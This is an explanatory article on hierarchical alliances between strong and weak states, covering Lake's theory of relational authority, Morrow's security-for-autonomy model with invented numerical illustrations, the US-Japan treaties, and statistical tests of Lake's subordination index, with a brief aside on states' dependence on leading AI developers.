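# Hierarchical alliances: protection in exchange for autonomy, from Cold War blocs to access to AI

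## What a hierarchical alliance is

A hierarchical alliance is an agreement in which a strong state, the protector, defends a weaker one, the client state, and gains a say over some of the client's decisions. Such alliances lie between a partnership of equals and an empire. The best-studied examples date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each formed alliances with weaker states, some of which are still in force.

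The alliance between the United States and Japan is a hierarchical alliance. The United States promises to help defend Japan, and Japan provides bases but does not promise to defend American territory. The two governments signed the present treaty on 19 January 1960, and the U.S. Senate's *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960), the print sent to senators before ratification, contains the full text. In Article V, each side declares that it "would act to meet the common danger" if anyone attacks either of them in territory that Japan administers. The article would not apply to an attack on California. Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, explained in his covering report that this was because Japan's constitution renounces war, which the Japanese government took to allow only the defence of Japan. In Article VI, Japan grants American land, air and naval forces the use of bases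 on its soil, for Japan's own security and for peace in the Far East.

Erika de Wet, a professor of international law at Graz, argues in the Lieber Institute's *A Tale of Tenacity, Tensions, and Ambiguity* (2026) that the promise to "act" does not oblige anyone to fight, only to consult and consider a response. In notes that accompanied the treaty, the United States agreed to consult Japan before making any major change in the forces or equipment it brings in, and before using the bases for combat operations other than the defence that Article V covers. Either government may leave on a year's notice once the treaty has run for ten years.

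President Eisenhower told the Senate that the treaty rested on "sovereign equality", and legally he was right. Some scholars would still place Japan below the United States in certain respects, and understanding why requires a few terms that they use more narrowly than newspapers do.

### Sovereignty, anarchy, authority and alliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. A sovereign state has final authority inside its borders, and other states recognise it and have no right to interfere. This authority can cover some matters and not others. Many members of the European Union, for example, decide their own defence policy but settle currency and trade policy through common institutions, so they are sovereign over defence but not over currency or trade. Some theorists deny that sovereignty can be partial and hold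 that a state is either sovereign or not.

If every state is sovereign, no government stands above them all. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. An anarchic world in this sense can be peaceful and orderly. Kenneth Waltz, who did most to make the idea central to the field, wrote that among sovereign states "none is entitled to command; none is required to obey". The American political scientist David Lake (2003) quotes and disputes that line in *The New Sovereignty in International Relations*.

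Authority is a right to command that gives others a duty to obey. A football referee has authority over the players, but a robber with a gun only has power over a victim. Lake therefore excludes orders of the form "do this, or die". Force may still stand in the background, often prominently, so long as the subordinate accepts some obligation to comply and the wider community accepts that the ruler may punish those who refuse. He suggests thinking of the strength of authority as how far a ruler's commands can depart from what the subordinate would have preferred while the subordinate still complies willingly. A ruler who can order only what others would have done anyway therefore has very little authority.

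ATOP, a dataset of alliance treaties, defines an alliance as a formal agreement among independent states to cooperate militarily in the face of actual or possible conflict. QoG's *Member of an Alliance*, an entry in a catalogue of political data, uses this definition, which does not require the states to be equal. In *Alliance treaties*, Poast and Dancy (2026) find historical parallels between alliance treaties and colonial agreements, and conclude that cooperation and unequal power can go together.

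### Authority without a law behind it

Most of the field quickly concluded from these definitions that no state can have authority over another, because there is no law above states. *Regional hierarchy* (Lake 2009) traces that conclusion to a formal-legal idea of authority, in which lawful institutions come first and give powers to whoever holds an office. Lake's example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, a film actor who became governor of California by winning a recall election that the state's constitution allowed. The office gave him the right to command, though nothing about the man had changed. No comparable office exists among states, so anyone who thinks of authority only in this way must deny that it exists between them.

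Lake accepts the formal-legal account for countries with a settled rule of law, but he rejects the assumption that it covers every case. He describes relational authority, which grows out of a continuing exchange. One party supplies order, meaning some safety from violence, some assurance that property will stay with its owner, and some expectation that others will keep their promises. The other party values that order enough to comply with the demands that sustain it, and comes to regard those demands as rightful. If the protector stops supplying order, the client withdraws its consent and the protector loses its authority. Lake borrows this model from social contract theories of how governments came to rule their citizens, and applies it to relations between states. A protector that keeps a client's enemies away may in time acquire the right to forbid that client certain alliances.

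Lake had already argued in *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007) that one state can govern some of another's affairs even though the world has no government. He says the objection that this is impossible in a world that is anarchic by definition commits a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of each part. Similarly, nobody is in charge of a playground without a teacher, but a little brother there may still obey his older sister.

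The logic is hard to fault, but it shows only that one state can have authority over another. Evidence that a particular pair of states has such a relationship is hard to get because, as Lake concedes, authority is nearly invisible when it works well. Nobody needs to issue a command if the client anticipates what the protector wants or has adopted the protector's preferences. Open orders and open defiance appear mostly when the relationship has begun to break down. An observer who sees a client comply therefore cannot easily tell whether it accepts an obligation, fears the consequences or simply agrees. This is the weakest point in the theory, and people who see domination where Lake sees a contract can often point to the same behaviour. Lake himself, in an article on China's rise, treats domination and authority as two forms of power that great powers usually mix.

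Waltz admitted that intermediate cases between anarchy and hierarchy exist, but thought them unimportant because the great powers shape world politics and remain fully sovereign towards one another. That view may be good enough for explaining a war between great powers, but it leaves out most of what a state like Japan has to decide about its own security.

### A matter of degree

Authority that rests on an exchange can be partial. Lake imagines numbering everything a client might do. The protector may have the right to regulate actions 1 to 5, while the rest remain the client's own business. If the protector later comes to regulate actions 1 to 8, its hierarchy over the client has grown. For example, a protector might have the right to forbid its client to ally with anyone else, but not to call that client into a war. If it gained the second right as well, the hierarchy would be larger.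 The possible relations range from anarchy, where the protector has no right to regulate any of the client's actions, to one where it may regulate all of them and the client decides nothing for itself.

Japan moved down this scale. Its first security treaty with the United States (The World and Japan Database, 1951) barred it from granting bases, or rights of garrison, manoeuvre or transit, to any third power without American consent. It also allowed American forces to help put down large riots stirred up by an outside power, if the Japanese government expressly asked. Japan could not end the treaty alone, because it would lapse only when both governments thought a satisfactory replacement was in place. In 1960 the negotiators dropped all these terms and added the duty to consult. The alliance and the American bases remained, but the United States controlled fewer of Japan's decisions.

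The drawback of counting actions is that the right to decide one large matter, such as whether a client may build nuclear weapons, can outweigh a dozen rights over small ones. A second formulation in Lake's 2003 essay is better on this point because it is based on who decides the matters that no agreement mentions. In an anarchic relation each state decides them for itself, while in a fully hierarchical one the dominant state decides everything it has not expressly handed back.

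Along this scale Lake marks several historical forms of security relation, which run as follows.

| Relation | What the weaker state gives up | Lake's example |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Nothing: it keeps full authority over its own decisions | None |
| Sphere of influence | The right to cooperate on security with rival powers | The United States and Latin America under the Monroe Doctrine |
| Protectorate | Control of its foreign affairs, or of broad areas of security policy | The United States and the Federated States of Micronesia after 1986 |
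| Informal empire | Much domestic policy too, where it bears on security, though it still deals with other states in its own name | The Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in the Cold War |
| Empire | Nearly all decisions | The colonial empires of the nineteenth century |

Economic relations fall on a parallel scale, from ordinary market exchange to dependencies, in which the dominant state controls the other's external trade or supplies its currency. A relationship can be high on one scale and low on the other. Lake judged in 2003 that American relations with Saudi Arabia had been fairly hierarchical in security since the 1991 Gulf War, but with little economic hierarchy.

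In 2003 Lake put alliances at the anarchic end of the security scale because allies keep full authority, including the authority to interpret their own treaty. By 2009 he had put diplomacy there and allowed that an alliance may contain a hierarchy. The later usage fits the documents better. Japan's 1951 treaty was an alliance by any ordinary definition, yet its clause on third powers is what one would expect in a sphere of influence. *Understanding spheres of influence in international politics* (2019) goes further and argues that the term "sphere of influence" covers practices of control and exclusion, which can occur within an empire, an alliance or any other hierarchy, rather than a separate type of relation. If so, it is better to treat the rows of the table as points on a scale than as categories for whole relationships, and to read treaties clause by clause.

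### Unequal power and equal exchange

Greater strength alone does not give a state authority over a weaker one. In the second half of the twentieth century, the United States was richer and militarily stronger than any country in South Asia, but these countries did not look to it for permission, and Lake's index of subordination shows virtually no American security hierarchy there.

Some scholars use the word "hierarchy" more loosely. In a review of the literature, *Hierarchies in World Politics*, Bially Mattern and Zarakol (2016) found a narrow sense, in which hierarchy means legitimate authority, and a broad sense, which covers many kinds of organised inequality. The choice matters most for a bloc such as the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, which rested heavily on force. It was plainly a hierarchy in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense it was one only so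 far as Eastern Europeans accepted Moscow's right to command, and many did not. Lake nevertheless lists the Soviet bloc among his examples, which is hard to reconcile with his own rule that pure coercion is not authority. The narrow sense is still more useful for studying a bargain, because it focuses on what the client accepts and why.

Members of a symmetric alliance want the same thing from one another: extra armed force against a common enemy, as France and Russia did against Germany before 1914. In an asymmetric alliance, a term from the political scientist James Morrow, one side mainly gains security and the other mainly gains autonomy, the freedom to pursue changes it wants. An alliance can be both at once. In *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, Miyaoka describes two layers in the present alliance between Japan and the United States. In the symmetric layer, both countries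 contribute defence and logistics. In the asymmetric layer beneath it, Japan offers bases, while the United States offers the ability to strike an enemy and nuclear deterrence.

A lopsided exchange is not necessarily a hierarchy, since a state could in principle lease out a base and keep control of every other decision. Lake doubts that this happens much with foreign troops. A protector that launches attacks from a client's territory makes the client a target whether it likes it or not, and troops stationed there can also restrain the client from provoking its neighbours. In Japan's case, the duty to consult limits the protector's control, and Eisenhower assured the Japanese prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, that the US government did not intend to act against Japan's wishes on the matters that duty covers. The two countries' 1960 agreement is probably best described as a limited hierarchy,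 confined mostly to the bases and the conflicts they might bring.

### Why AI raises the question

A few companies in the United States and China make the most capable AI models, and other states depend on them. So far this is only inequality, and it gives neither Washington nor Beijing a right to command anyone. It would become something like a hierarchical alliance if the leading state offered protection and access to its models, and its clients in return gave it the right to decide what they train, on which chips and with which partners.

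## How security is exchanged for autonomy

James Morrow's model of asymmetric alliances, published in 1991 in "Alliances and Asymmetry", explains why a strong state and a weak one might both want such a bargain. Morrow proposed it as an alternative to the older view that allies simply add up their forces.

### The older view

In the older view, which political scientists call capability aggregation, states value allies for the forces they bring. A state that fears an enemy looks for others that fear it too, and together they field more soldiers, ships and aircraft than any of them could alone. Turney's 2017 dissertation on how strong states write alliance treaties with weak ones, *Putting Power on Paper*, traces this idea through several schools. Waltz expected weaker states to combine against the most powerful state, while Stephen Walt expected them to combine against the most threatening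 one, which may be a lesser power that is nearby, hostile and well armed for attack.

This describes France and Russia before 1914 reasonably well, but it does not explain why a superpower would ally with a country that has a small army. Istomin observes in *Management of Security Commitments in Asymmetric Alliances* (2021) that alliances between equals have almost disappeared since the mid-twentieth century. Alliances led by one major power have spread instead, even though the leader gains little strength from much weaker allies. Turney reports that almost half of all alliances over the last two centuries have been asymmetric.

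Even strong states have not always allied to gain military strength. The historian Paul Schroeder, whose work Turney uses, studied European alliances from 1815 to 1945 and found several that he called "pacts of restraint". A government signed one to get some control over its partner, and sometimes became militarily weaker as a result.

### Morrow's model

Morrow starts from the fact that any government likes how some international questions are settled and dislikes how others are. It may be content with its borders, for example, but want a neighbour to open its ports. According to Miyaoka, Morrow defines a state's security as how well it can preserve the settlements it likes, and its autonomy as "the freedom to pursue desired changes in the status quo". In a later review article, *Alliances*, Morrow criticised neorealists, followers of the school Waltz founded, for failing to see that all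 states have interests in both preserving and changing the status quo.

Each state values both goods, so its welfare is a function U(S, A), which rises when either its security S or its autonomy A rises. An alliance changes both amounts. A state gains by joining if

U(S + ΔS, A + ΔA) > U(S, A),

where ΔS and ΔA are the changes that the alliance would bring. The condition has to hold for each ally separately, or one of them will refuse to sign.

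In an asymmetric alliance, the client gains security and loses autonomy. The protector gains autonomy but may lose a little security, because it now has another country to defend. Morrow thought that security comes mainly from an ally's military capabilities. A minor power largely lacks these, so it has to concede autonomy instead. It can offer the protector bases from which to reach other regions, or a say in the minor power's foreign and even domestic policy.

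Morrow uses "autonomy" here for two slightly different things. A client that promises not to ally with a third power loses some freedom to seek changes abroad, whereas one that leases out an airfield mainly loses control over what happens on its own land. In the second case, the protector gains the freedom to act further afield. The model treats these losses and gains as amounts of a single good that passes from one state to the other. This simplifies the arithmetic but hides the difficulty of saying what the protector gains.

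### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Morrow. Suppose that each state's welfare is U = √(S × A).

The client starts with little security (S = 2) and a lot of autonomy (A = 8), so U = √(2 × 8) = 4. A protector offers to defend it, which would raise its security to 6. The client would be as well off as before if its autonomy fell to 16 / 6 ≈ 2.67, so it would concede at most 8 − 2.67 = 5.33.

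The protector starts with security S = 9 and autonomy A = 4, so U = √36 = 6. Defending the client exposes the protector to risk, which lowers its security to 8. To break even, it needs 8 × A = 36, so its autonomy must rise by 0.5 to 4.5.

If the protector gains all the autonomy that the client gives up, any concession between 0.5 and 5.33 leaves both better off. A concession of 2, for instance, raises the client's welfare from 4 to 6 and the protector's from 6 to 6.93. A concession of 4 raises the client's welfare to 4.90 and the protector's to 8.

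The range is wide because the two states start with very different holdings. With this function, a state making a small trade will give up about A/S units of autonomy per unit of security. That ratio is 8/2 = 4 for the client and 4/9, or about 0.44, for the protector, so the client values extra security nine times as highly as the protector does. Two states with identical holdings would value it equally and have no reason to make this kind of trade, though they might still pool their armies.

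The condition that both sides must gain sets only the limits of the concession. Its size within those limits depends on how well each side negotiates and on its outside option, the best it can get without this agreement. A client that could turn to another protector can hold out for a smaller concession. The security figures hold only if both sides keep their promises. A client that suspects its protector might not come (abandonment) should count on less than 6, and a protector that fears being drawn into the client's quarrels (entrapment) should expect to end below 8.

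### When the threat grows

In the example, a client in greater danger gives up more autonomy only if the protector can still defend it without too great a burden. In the table, the client's starting autonomy is always 8 and the protector always starts at S = 9 and A = 4. Only the threat's effect on security changes.

| Case | Client's security alone | Client's security with protection | Protector's security after allying | Least the protector accepts | Most the client concedes |
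|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 5.33 |
| Greater threat, protection works as well as before | 1 | 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 6.67 |
| Greater threat, protection is riskier for the protector | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1.14 | 6.67 |
| Overwhelming threat, protection is risky and does little | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

In the second case, the client's position without an ally has worsened, so it will concede more, and the top of the range rises. In the third, the protector also asks for more, but the range is still wider than in the original example. In the last case, the protector would need at least 5 and the client would offer at most 4, so they make no alliance, even though this is when the client needs one most.

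*Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) likewise treats an alliance as a form of insurance, in which a higher risk means a higher premium. Unlike fire insurance, which does nothing to prevent fires, a promise of military help may prevent an attack. The allies can then share what they save by avoiding a war, which the paper calls a "deterrence surplus". Defending even a badly threatened client may therefore be little burden to a protector whose promise is likely to deter the enemy. The risk in the table's last two rows is greatest when the protector expects to have to fight.

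### What the protector gains

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the protector gains one unit of autonomy for each unit the client gives up. If the protector could use only a tenth of what the client gave up, the client would have to concede 5 units for the protector to gain its 0.5, and the range would shrink to between 5 and 5.33. If the protector could use only a twentieth, no deal would be possible.

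Istomin agrees that the protector gains influence over the client, but his main criticism of the formula "security for autonomy" is that it doesn't explain how the protector benefits from that influence. He sorts the benefits by whether they concern the client's internal development or its foreign policy, and by whether the protector wants to hold the client back or change what it does.

| | Client's internal development | Client's foreign policy |
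|---|---|---|
| Holding the client back | Stopping it from becoming an independent power | Limiting its ties with the protector's rivals |
| Changing what it does | Strengthening a weak state so that disorder does not spread | Getting bases, diplomatic support and help with military operations |

Istomin gives American examples for most of these. By defending Japan and West Germany, the United States kept them from acquiring nuclear weapons. It had less success with France, which built its own. During the Cold War it pressed allies to restrict trade and technology transfers to the Soviet bloc. From the 1990s on, it valued its allies' political loyalty as well as their practical help in its operations in Yugoslavia, Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

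Some of these benefits do not fit Morrow's definition of autonomy well. A protector that stops a client from becoming a rival is preserving a state of affairs it likes, which in Morrow's terms is security. Such a protector may gain both security and autonomy, and would then accept a smaller concession than the example suggests.

Istomin also adds a condition to the simple model. A major power should form an alliance only if b − c ≥ a > 0, where b is the alliance's benefit to the protector, c is its cost and a is the net value of the best alternative way of getting the same influence. The protector might get much of what it wants through aid, trade or a looser partnership. This helps explain why great powers do not offer protection to every state that would give up autonomy for it. China and India are reluctant to promise military help even to states with which they have close ties. Russia,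 the case Istomin studies in detail, has allied with several of its neighbours but has not made similar promises further away. Lake, in a 1996 article, instead analysed the protector's choice by weighing the danger that a partner will behave opportunistically against the cost of governing it.

The protector's gains can also affect whether it keeps its promise. *Signaling Commitments by Investing Costs* (Sprecher, 1999) applied Morrow's trade-off to twenty alliances meant to deter an enemy. Once a crisis had begun, protectors were more likely to intervene if it threatened major autonomy benefits, even when they were weaker than the attacker. A valuable concession from the client therefore gives the protector a reason to fight. This makes a large concession somewhat less one-sided than it looks, and it might lead a nervous client to offer more than the protector demands.

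### Morrow's evidence

Morrow tested his ideas statistically on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. He sorted states into minor powers, major powers and superpowers. He counted 26 symmetric and 16 asymmetric alliances in the nineteenth century, and 62 symmetric and 60 asymmetric ones in the twentieth. The asymmetric alliances lasted longer on average in both centuries.

He had expected this result, and one of his reasons follows from the model. If two equals pool their armies and one army then doubles in size, the stronger ally contributes more and will want more in return, so the two must renegotiate and may fail. In an asymmetric alliance, the client contributes bases or influence, which are worth about as much to the protector whether the client has ten divisions or five. The protector still supplies most of the client's security, so what each side gets from the trade changes little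 when the client's strength changes.

A later study with more cases partly supports Morrow. *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (Bennett, 1997) examined 207 alliances with a hazard model, a statistical method that estimates how likely an alliance that has survived so far is to end in the next period. The model also accounted for conditions that changed during an alliance's life. Key parts of the security-autonomy model affected duration as Morrow had predicted. The evidence for capability aggregation was weaker. One of its hypotheses received some support, but another of its variables had a significant effect in the wrong direction. Bennett also found that alliances became more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted, which counts against the idea that they survive because they gradually turn into institutions.

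Turney studied the treaties of two-party alliances from 1815 to 2003. Asymmetric alliances made up about 62 per cent of those whose treaties included formal provisions such as basing rights and military aid, and their provisions were also more extensive. This counts against the idea that allies need such provisions mainly to combine their forces, which would lead one to expect most of them between equals. She argues that the provisions are more common in asymmetric alliances because they suit an exchange of unlike goods and because a major power is in a strong position to insist on them.

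These findings favour Morrow over the older view, but they are weaker evidence that clients accept the exchange freely. An alliance might last because both sides are content with it or because the stronger one will not let the weaker one leave, so duration alone cannot distinguish the two. The power to write detailed terms into a treaty is equally compatible with a fair contract and an imposed one. None of these tests measures how much autonomy a client gave up, which is what the theory is about.

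### Threat and price together

*The cost of security* (Johnson, 2015) uses a bargaining model with three actors: a state that may be attacked, a possible defender and a possible challenger. The threatened state first bargains with the defender over what it must concede for an alliance, and then has to respond to the challenger.

In Johnson's model the threat is endogenous, meaning that the model determines it together with the concessions, whereas the worked example above assumed it. The challenger's behaviour depends partly on whether the threatened state has an ally, and the state's need for an ally depends on what the challenger would otherwise do. This matters when judging from history how much a state gives up for protection. A client with a strong protector may live in peace for decades, and an observer who assumed that the peace did not depend on the alliance would conclude that the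 client was giving up a great deal of autonomy for protection it did not need.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dispute is worth 100 to the threatened state, and leave aside any losses from fighting. If the state's chance of winning a war is 0.2 alone and 0.7 with an ally, the alliance is worth 50 to it, and it should be willing to concede up to that much. If its chance alone were already 0.8, no ally could be worth more than 20. If an ally could raise its chance only from 0.2 to 0.25, the alliance would be worth just 5, however desperate the state might be.

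In Johnson's model, how much autonomy a state concedes depends on its strength relative to its challenger and on how far the alliance would change that balance, not on the absolute size of its army. A fairly powerful country may therefore have to concede a lot if its enemy is much stronger, while a tiny country with weak neighbours need not concede anything.

He tested this on the policy concessions that states promised in alliance treaties, and he describes his study as the first to examine such concessions across a large number of cases. States conceded more when they were unlikely to defeat their challengers alone, and when their ally had a large effect on their chance of winning. This is good evidence that clients concede more when protection is worth more to them. Japan fits the pattern, since it was disarmed and close to the Soviet Union in 1951, when it granted the United States extensive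 rights.

However, treaty texts leave out concessions that the allies agree on later or never write down. They also leave out cases like the one Lake describes, in which a client complies before anyone asks. Johnson's data may therefore understate what some clients give up.

A client may also have to make concessions to states other than its protector. *Alliances Commitment Problems War (2021)* is a formal model of the period before a new alliance takes effect. Because military help takes time to organise, an enemy that expects an alliance has a reason to attack before the allies are ready. The prospective allies can sometimes prevent this by offering the enemy concessions that make up for its coming loss of power, which may be why alliances so rarely provoke preventive wars. In *Fighting to Be Friends*, another formal model, the protector cannot tell whether a would-be client shares its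 preferences. The client can reassure it by conceding more to the protector's existing allies and taking a harder line with its rivals. Australia may be an example. Until 1950 it regarded Japan as its main security threat and opposed Japan's recovery, but in 1951, the year of its alliance with the United States, it signed a peace agreement that was generous to Japan.

### The objection from Japan

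Studies that cover many treaties show little about how the amount of autonomy a client gives up for protection changes during an alliance. Miyaoka follows one client, Japan, over about sixty years and finds that Morrow's model leaves much of what happened unexplained.

Morrow expected an ally to demand more autonomy from its partner as its own military capabilities grew. In the worked example, a client that became strong enough to have a security of 4 without help would have a welfare of √32, or 5.66, on its own. If protection still raised its security to 6, it would concede at most 2.67 of autonomy, half the earlier limit. A client that had been conceding 4 would therefore want some autonomy back. Miyaoka notes that some scholars have described South Korea in roughly this way, as seeking to recover autonomy as it grew stronger.

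Japan did more over time for its own defence and for the alliance. Its military spending rose from the 1960s on, except in the 2000s. In 1978 Japan and the United States agreed on guidelines for cooperation that focused on an attack on Japan itself. New guidelines in 1997 extended cooperation to crises in the surrounding area, and in the 2000s Japan sent forces to the Indian Ocean and Iraq for logistics and reconstruction. In 2014 its cabinet accepted that Japan could use force to defend another country in some cases, and new guidelines in 2015 provided for this.

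Japan's concessions did not shrink at the same pace. The area of the American bases fell sharply in the 1950s but changed little between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. In 1972 the United States returned Okinawa, the island prefecture it had governed since the war, to Japanese rule but kept most of its large bases there. In 1978 Japan also began paying part of the cost of keeping American troops on its soil. These payments peaked in 1999 and then declined, but Japan's spending on relocating American forces has risen since 2007.

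Miyaoka concludes that Morrow was wrong to treat autonomy as the only thing a weaker ally supplies. The United States had asked its allies for more from the start. A 1948 Senate resolution required them to provide "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid", and the 1960 treaty with Japan repeats the phrase. Miyaoka offers three possible reasons why Japan's concessions persisted: the alliance took on more missions over time, the Americans feared that it would be hard to get back a base they had given up, and the bases serve both sides by extending American reach and protecting Japan.

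The last of these fits the simple model least well. The Japanese government regards the American troops as a tripwire, since an attack on Japan would probably kill some of them and bring the United States into the war. In the example, suppose that hosting a base lowers the client's autonomy from 8 to 7 but raises its security under the alliance from 6 to 7. Its welfare is then √(7 × 7) = 7, compared with √(6 × 8) = 6.93 for protection without the base or any other concession. The client would rather have the base, and might resist if the protector proposed to leave. Describing the base as a concession made in exchange for protection is therefore misleading, because the base also provides part of the protection.

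The rest of the objection is less conclusive. Morrow's condition gives a range of acceptable concessions, so a client conceding much less than its limit could grow much stronger and still have no reason to renegotiate. Johnson's findings also suggest a cause beyond Miyaoka's three, which is that Japan's need for help may hardly have fallen if its enemies grew stronger as it did. Base area and payments were also only two of Japan's concessions, and it had already recovered some important rights in 1960, when the new treaty dropped the American veto over bases for third powers. The Japanese case shows that a client's concessions need not shrink as it grows stronger, but it does not show that Japan was conceding more than protection was worth to it.

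Morrow, Johnson and Miyaoka all assume that a state has a single level of welfare. In Japan, however, the effects of the alliance are uneven. The 2021 defence white paper says in one sentence that the American forces deter attacks and that they affect the people who live near them. The whole country shares the deterrence, but the noise and the loss of land fall heavily on Okinawa.

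## Measuring subordination and its effects

Lake tried to measure how much control a protector has, which the studies that tested Morrow's trade-off did not do. His index of security hierarchy scores how subordinate each country was to the United States in each year from 1950 to 2000. He presented it in his 2007 article and used it again in his book *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009).

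### How Lake scores a country

The index has two parts. One is the number of American troops in a country divided by the country's population. Lake assumes that the more troops there are per inhabitant, the more say the United States has over whether the country goes to war. He divides each figure by Panama's 1995 figure, the highest that year, which therefore scores T = 1.

The other part concerns outside options. A country whose allies are all American allies too has nobody else to turn to, while one with allies of its own can more easily resist American demands. Lake counts the allies that a country does not share with the United States and gives it a score of

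A = 1 / (1 + n),

where n is that number. The extra 1 is there because he treats every state as its own ally, which prevents division by zero. A country that has no alliance with the United States scores A = 0. In 1995 nearly all countries in the Americas and Western Europe had the highest score.

Lake then adds T and A and divides the sum by the highest sum for 1995, which was again Panama's. That highest sum was 2 if Panama, like almost all its neighbours, also had the top score on alliances.

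Suppose, with invented figures, that Panama had 3 American soldiers per thousand inhabitants in 1995. Another country has 10 million people and 6,000 American soldiers, or 0.6 per thousand, so T = 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. It is allied with the United States and with three states that are not American allies, so A = 1/4. Its index is (0.2 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.225, a little under a quarter of Panama's. The table shows what would change the country's index.

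| Case | T | A | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| The United States doubles its troops | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| The country drops one outside ally | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| It drops all three outside allies | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| It drops all three, and the American troops leave | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| It ends the American alliance, but the troops stay | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Oddly, a country with no American soldiers scores half as much as Panama on the index if its only alliance is with the United States, while a country with many American soldiers may score much less if it never signed a treaty. Lake admits that the alliance measure misses Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel, which were American allies in practice but not by treaty. The omission of Saudi Arabia is awkward because he had described its security relations with Washington as fairly hierarchical.

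A deeper problem is that the scores do not distinguish a client that is content with American influence from one that has no alternative. Lake argues that they measure authority and not mere power, because the ties behind them are more or less voluntary. On his view, a client could look for other allies, and if it does not, it probably regards American influence as legitimate. That is plausible for Canada, but much less so for a country that no other great power would defend.

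Lake's 2024 book, *Indirect Rule*, adds another difficulty. It describes how a dominant power supports a sympathetic elite faction in a weaker state so that the faction can govern and carry out the policies the dominant power prefers. Fordham points out in a short review that this makes the opposing faction worse off and is likely to breed hostility. A client ruled this way has alliances that reflect the governing faction's wishes, which most citizens may not share.

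Lake also has an index of economic hierarchy, again with two parts. The first is a four-point scale for how closely a country ties its currency to the dollar. From loosest to tightest, the points are a floating exchange rate, a peg that the government adjusts in small steps, a fixed rate, and a currency board or the use of the dollar itself. The second is trade dependence, which is trade with the United States as a share of GDP minus the combined share for Britain, China, France and Russia, with negative results set to zero. If a country's trade with the United States were 30 per cent of GDP and its trade with the other four were 12 per cent, its figure would be 18 before rescaling. Canada had the highest economic index in 1995.

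### The four effects

Lake claims that hierarchy has four effects on how protectors and clients behave. UC San Diego's *Data* page, which lists the files behind his books, shows that he tested these claims on several kinds of data.

| Claimed effect | Data in the 2009 book | Lake's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clients spend a smaller share of GDP on defence | Countries, year by year | The protector supplies part of their security |
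| Clients trade more, especially with the same protector's other clients | Countries, year by year, and pairs of countries | They share trading rules, and the protector can help settle disputes |
| The protector is more likely to help a client in a crisis | International crises, from two separate datasets | Clients would stop accepting its authority if it never helped |
| Clients are more likely to join the protector's wars | Coalitions | Joining shows that they accept its leadership |

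He allows for exceptions to the third. A protector that always came to the rescue would encourage its clients to pick fights, so protectors have a reason to keep their promises slightly uncertain. On the fourth, he concedes that many clients contribute few troops or none, and that much of their support is symbolic. His example of the Latin American states that followed the United States into the two world wars is reasonable, but those wars ended before his data begin.

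In his 2007 article, Lake found that states in hierarchical relationships spent significantly less on defence relative to GDP than other states did, and concluded that "subordination pays". He found this relationship with the security index but not with the economic index. He attributed the difference either to errors in his measure or to the fact that economic dependence on the United States does not guarantee American protection.

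### How large the effects are

Miles Williams re-analysed the 2007 data in *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes. He replaced Lake's linear regression with a quasi-Poisson model, which suits data like defence spending, where some values are zero and a few are very high. He also accounted for each country's wealth, level of democracy, military capabilities and other alliances, and whether it was involved in a military dispute that year.

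The coefficient on security hierarchy was −1.46, with a p-value of 0.004. If hierarchy and defence spending were unrelated, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about four times in a thousand. In this kind of model, a one-point rise in the index multiplies expected spending by e^(−1.46), or about 0.23. A country that would spend 4 per cent of GDP on defence with an index of 0 would spend about 1.9 per cent with an index of 0.5, and about 0.9 per cent with an index of 1, Panama's level in 1995.

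These effects are very large, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 38 to 91 per cent for the cut associated with a one-point change. A one-point change is also very large, because few countries ever came near a score of 1. A rise of 0.1 would be associated with a cut of about 14 per cent, such as from 4 per cent of GDP to roughly 3.5.

Williams then tested whether subordinate countries start fewer militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Lake's article had not asked this, but they should start fewer if the United States keeps order among its clients. In the model, a one-point rise in the index multiplies the odds of starting a dispute by about 0.38 (coefficient −0.96, p = 0.018). Williams predicted a yearly chance of up to 8 per cent for countries at the bottom of the index and about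 3 per cent at a score of 1, which would mean a dispute every thirty years or so instead of every twelve or thirteen. The 95 per cent interval for the 3 per cent estimate is wider still, from about 1.5 to 6.9 per cent.

Economic hierarchy had no significant effect on defence spending (coefficient 0.12, p = 0.61) or disputes (coefficient −0.21, p = 0.30). This fits Lake's theory fairly well, since a client does not gain military protection by tying its currency to the dollar.

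One control makes the estimates harder to interpret. Williams held constant the number of other alliances a country has, but half of Lake's index depends on how many allies a country has apart from those it shares with the United States. The model may therefore attribute to other alliances some of the effect of what Lake calls hierarchy. Countries with more outside allies spent more on defence and had more disputes, as Lake would expect, so the true difference between subordinate and independent states could be larger than estimated. Williams calls the analysis "highly contingent" and says it needs further checks.

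### Comparing regions or comparing countries

A more serious weakness appears in a footnote to Lake's 2009 article. The coefficients on hierarchy usually stopped being statistically significant when he added regional dummy variables, which make the model compare countries only with others in the same region.

If every country in the Americas had an index of 0.5 and spent 1.5 per cent of GDP on defence, while every country in South Asia had an index of 0 and spent 4 per cent, a regression on all of them would show that hierarchy cuts spending sharply. With regional dummies it would show nothing, because no country would differ from its neighbours in either respect. The actual data are similar but less extreme. American security hierarchy was high in the Americas and Western Europe and close to zero in South Asia and southern Africa throughout the period.

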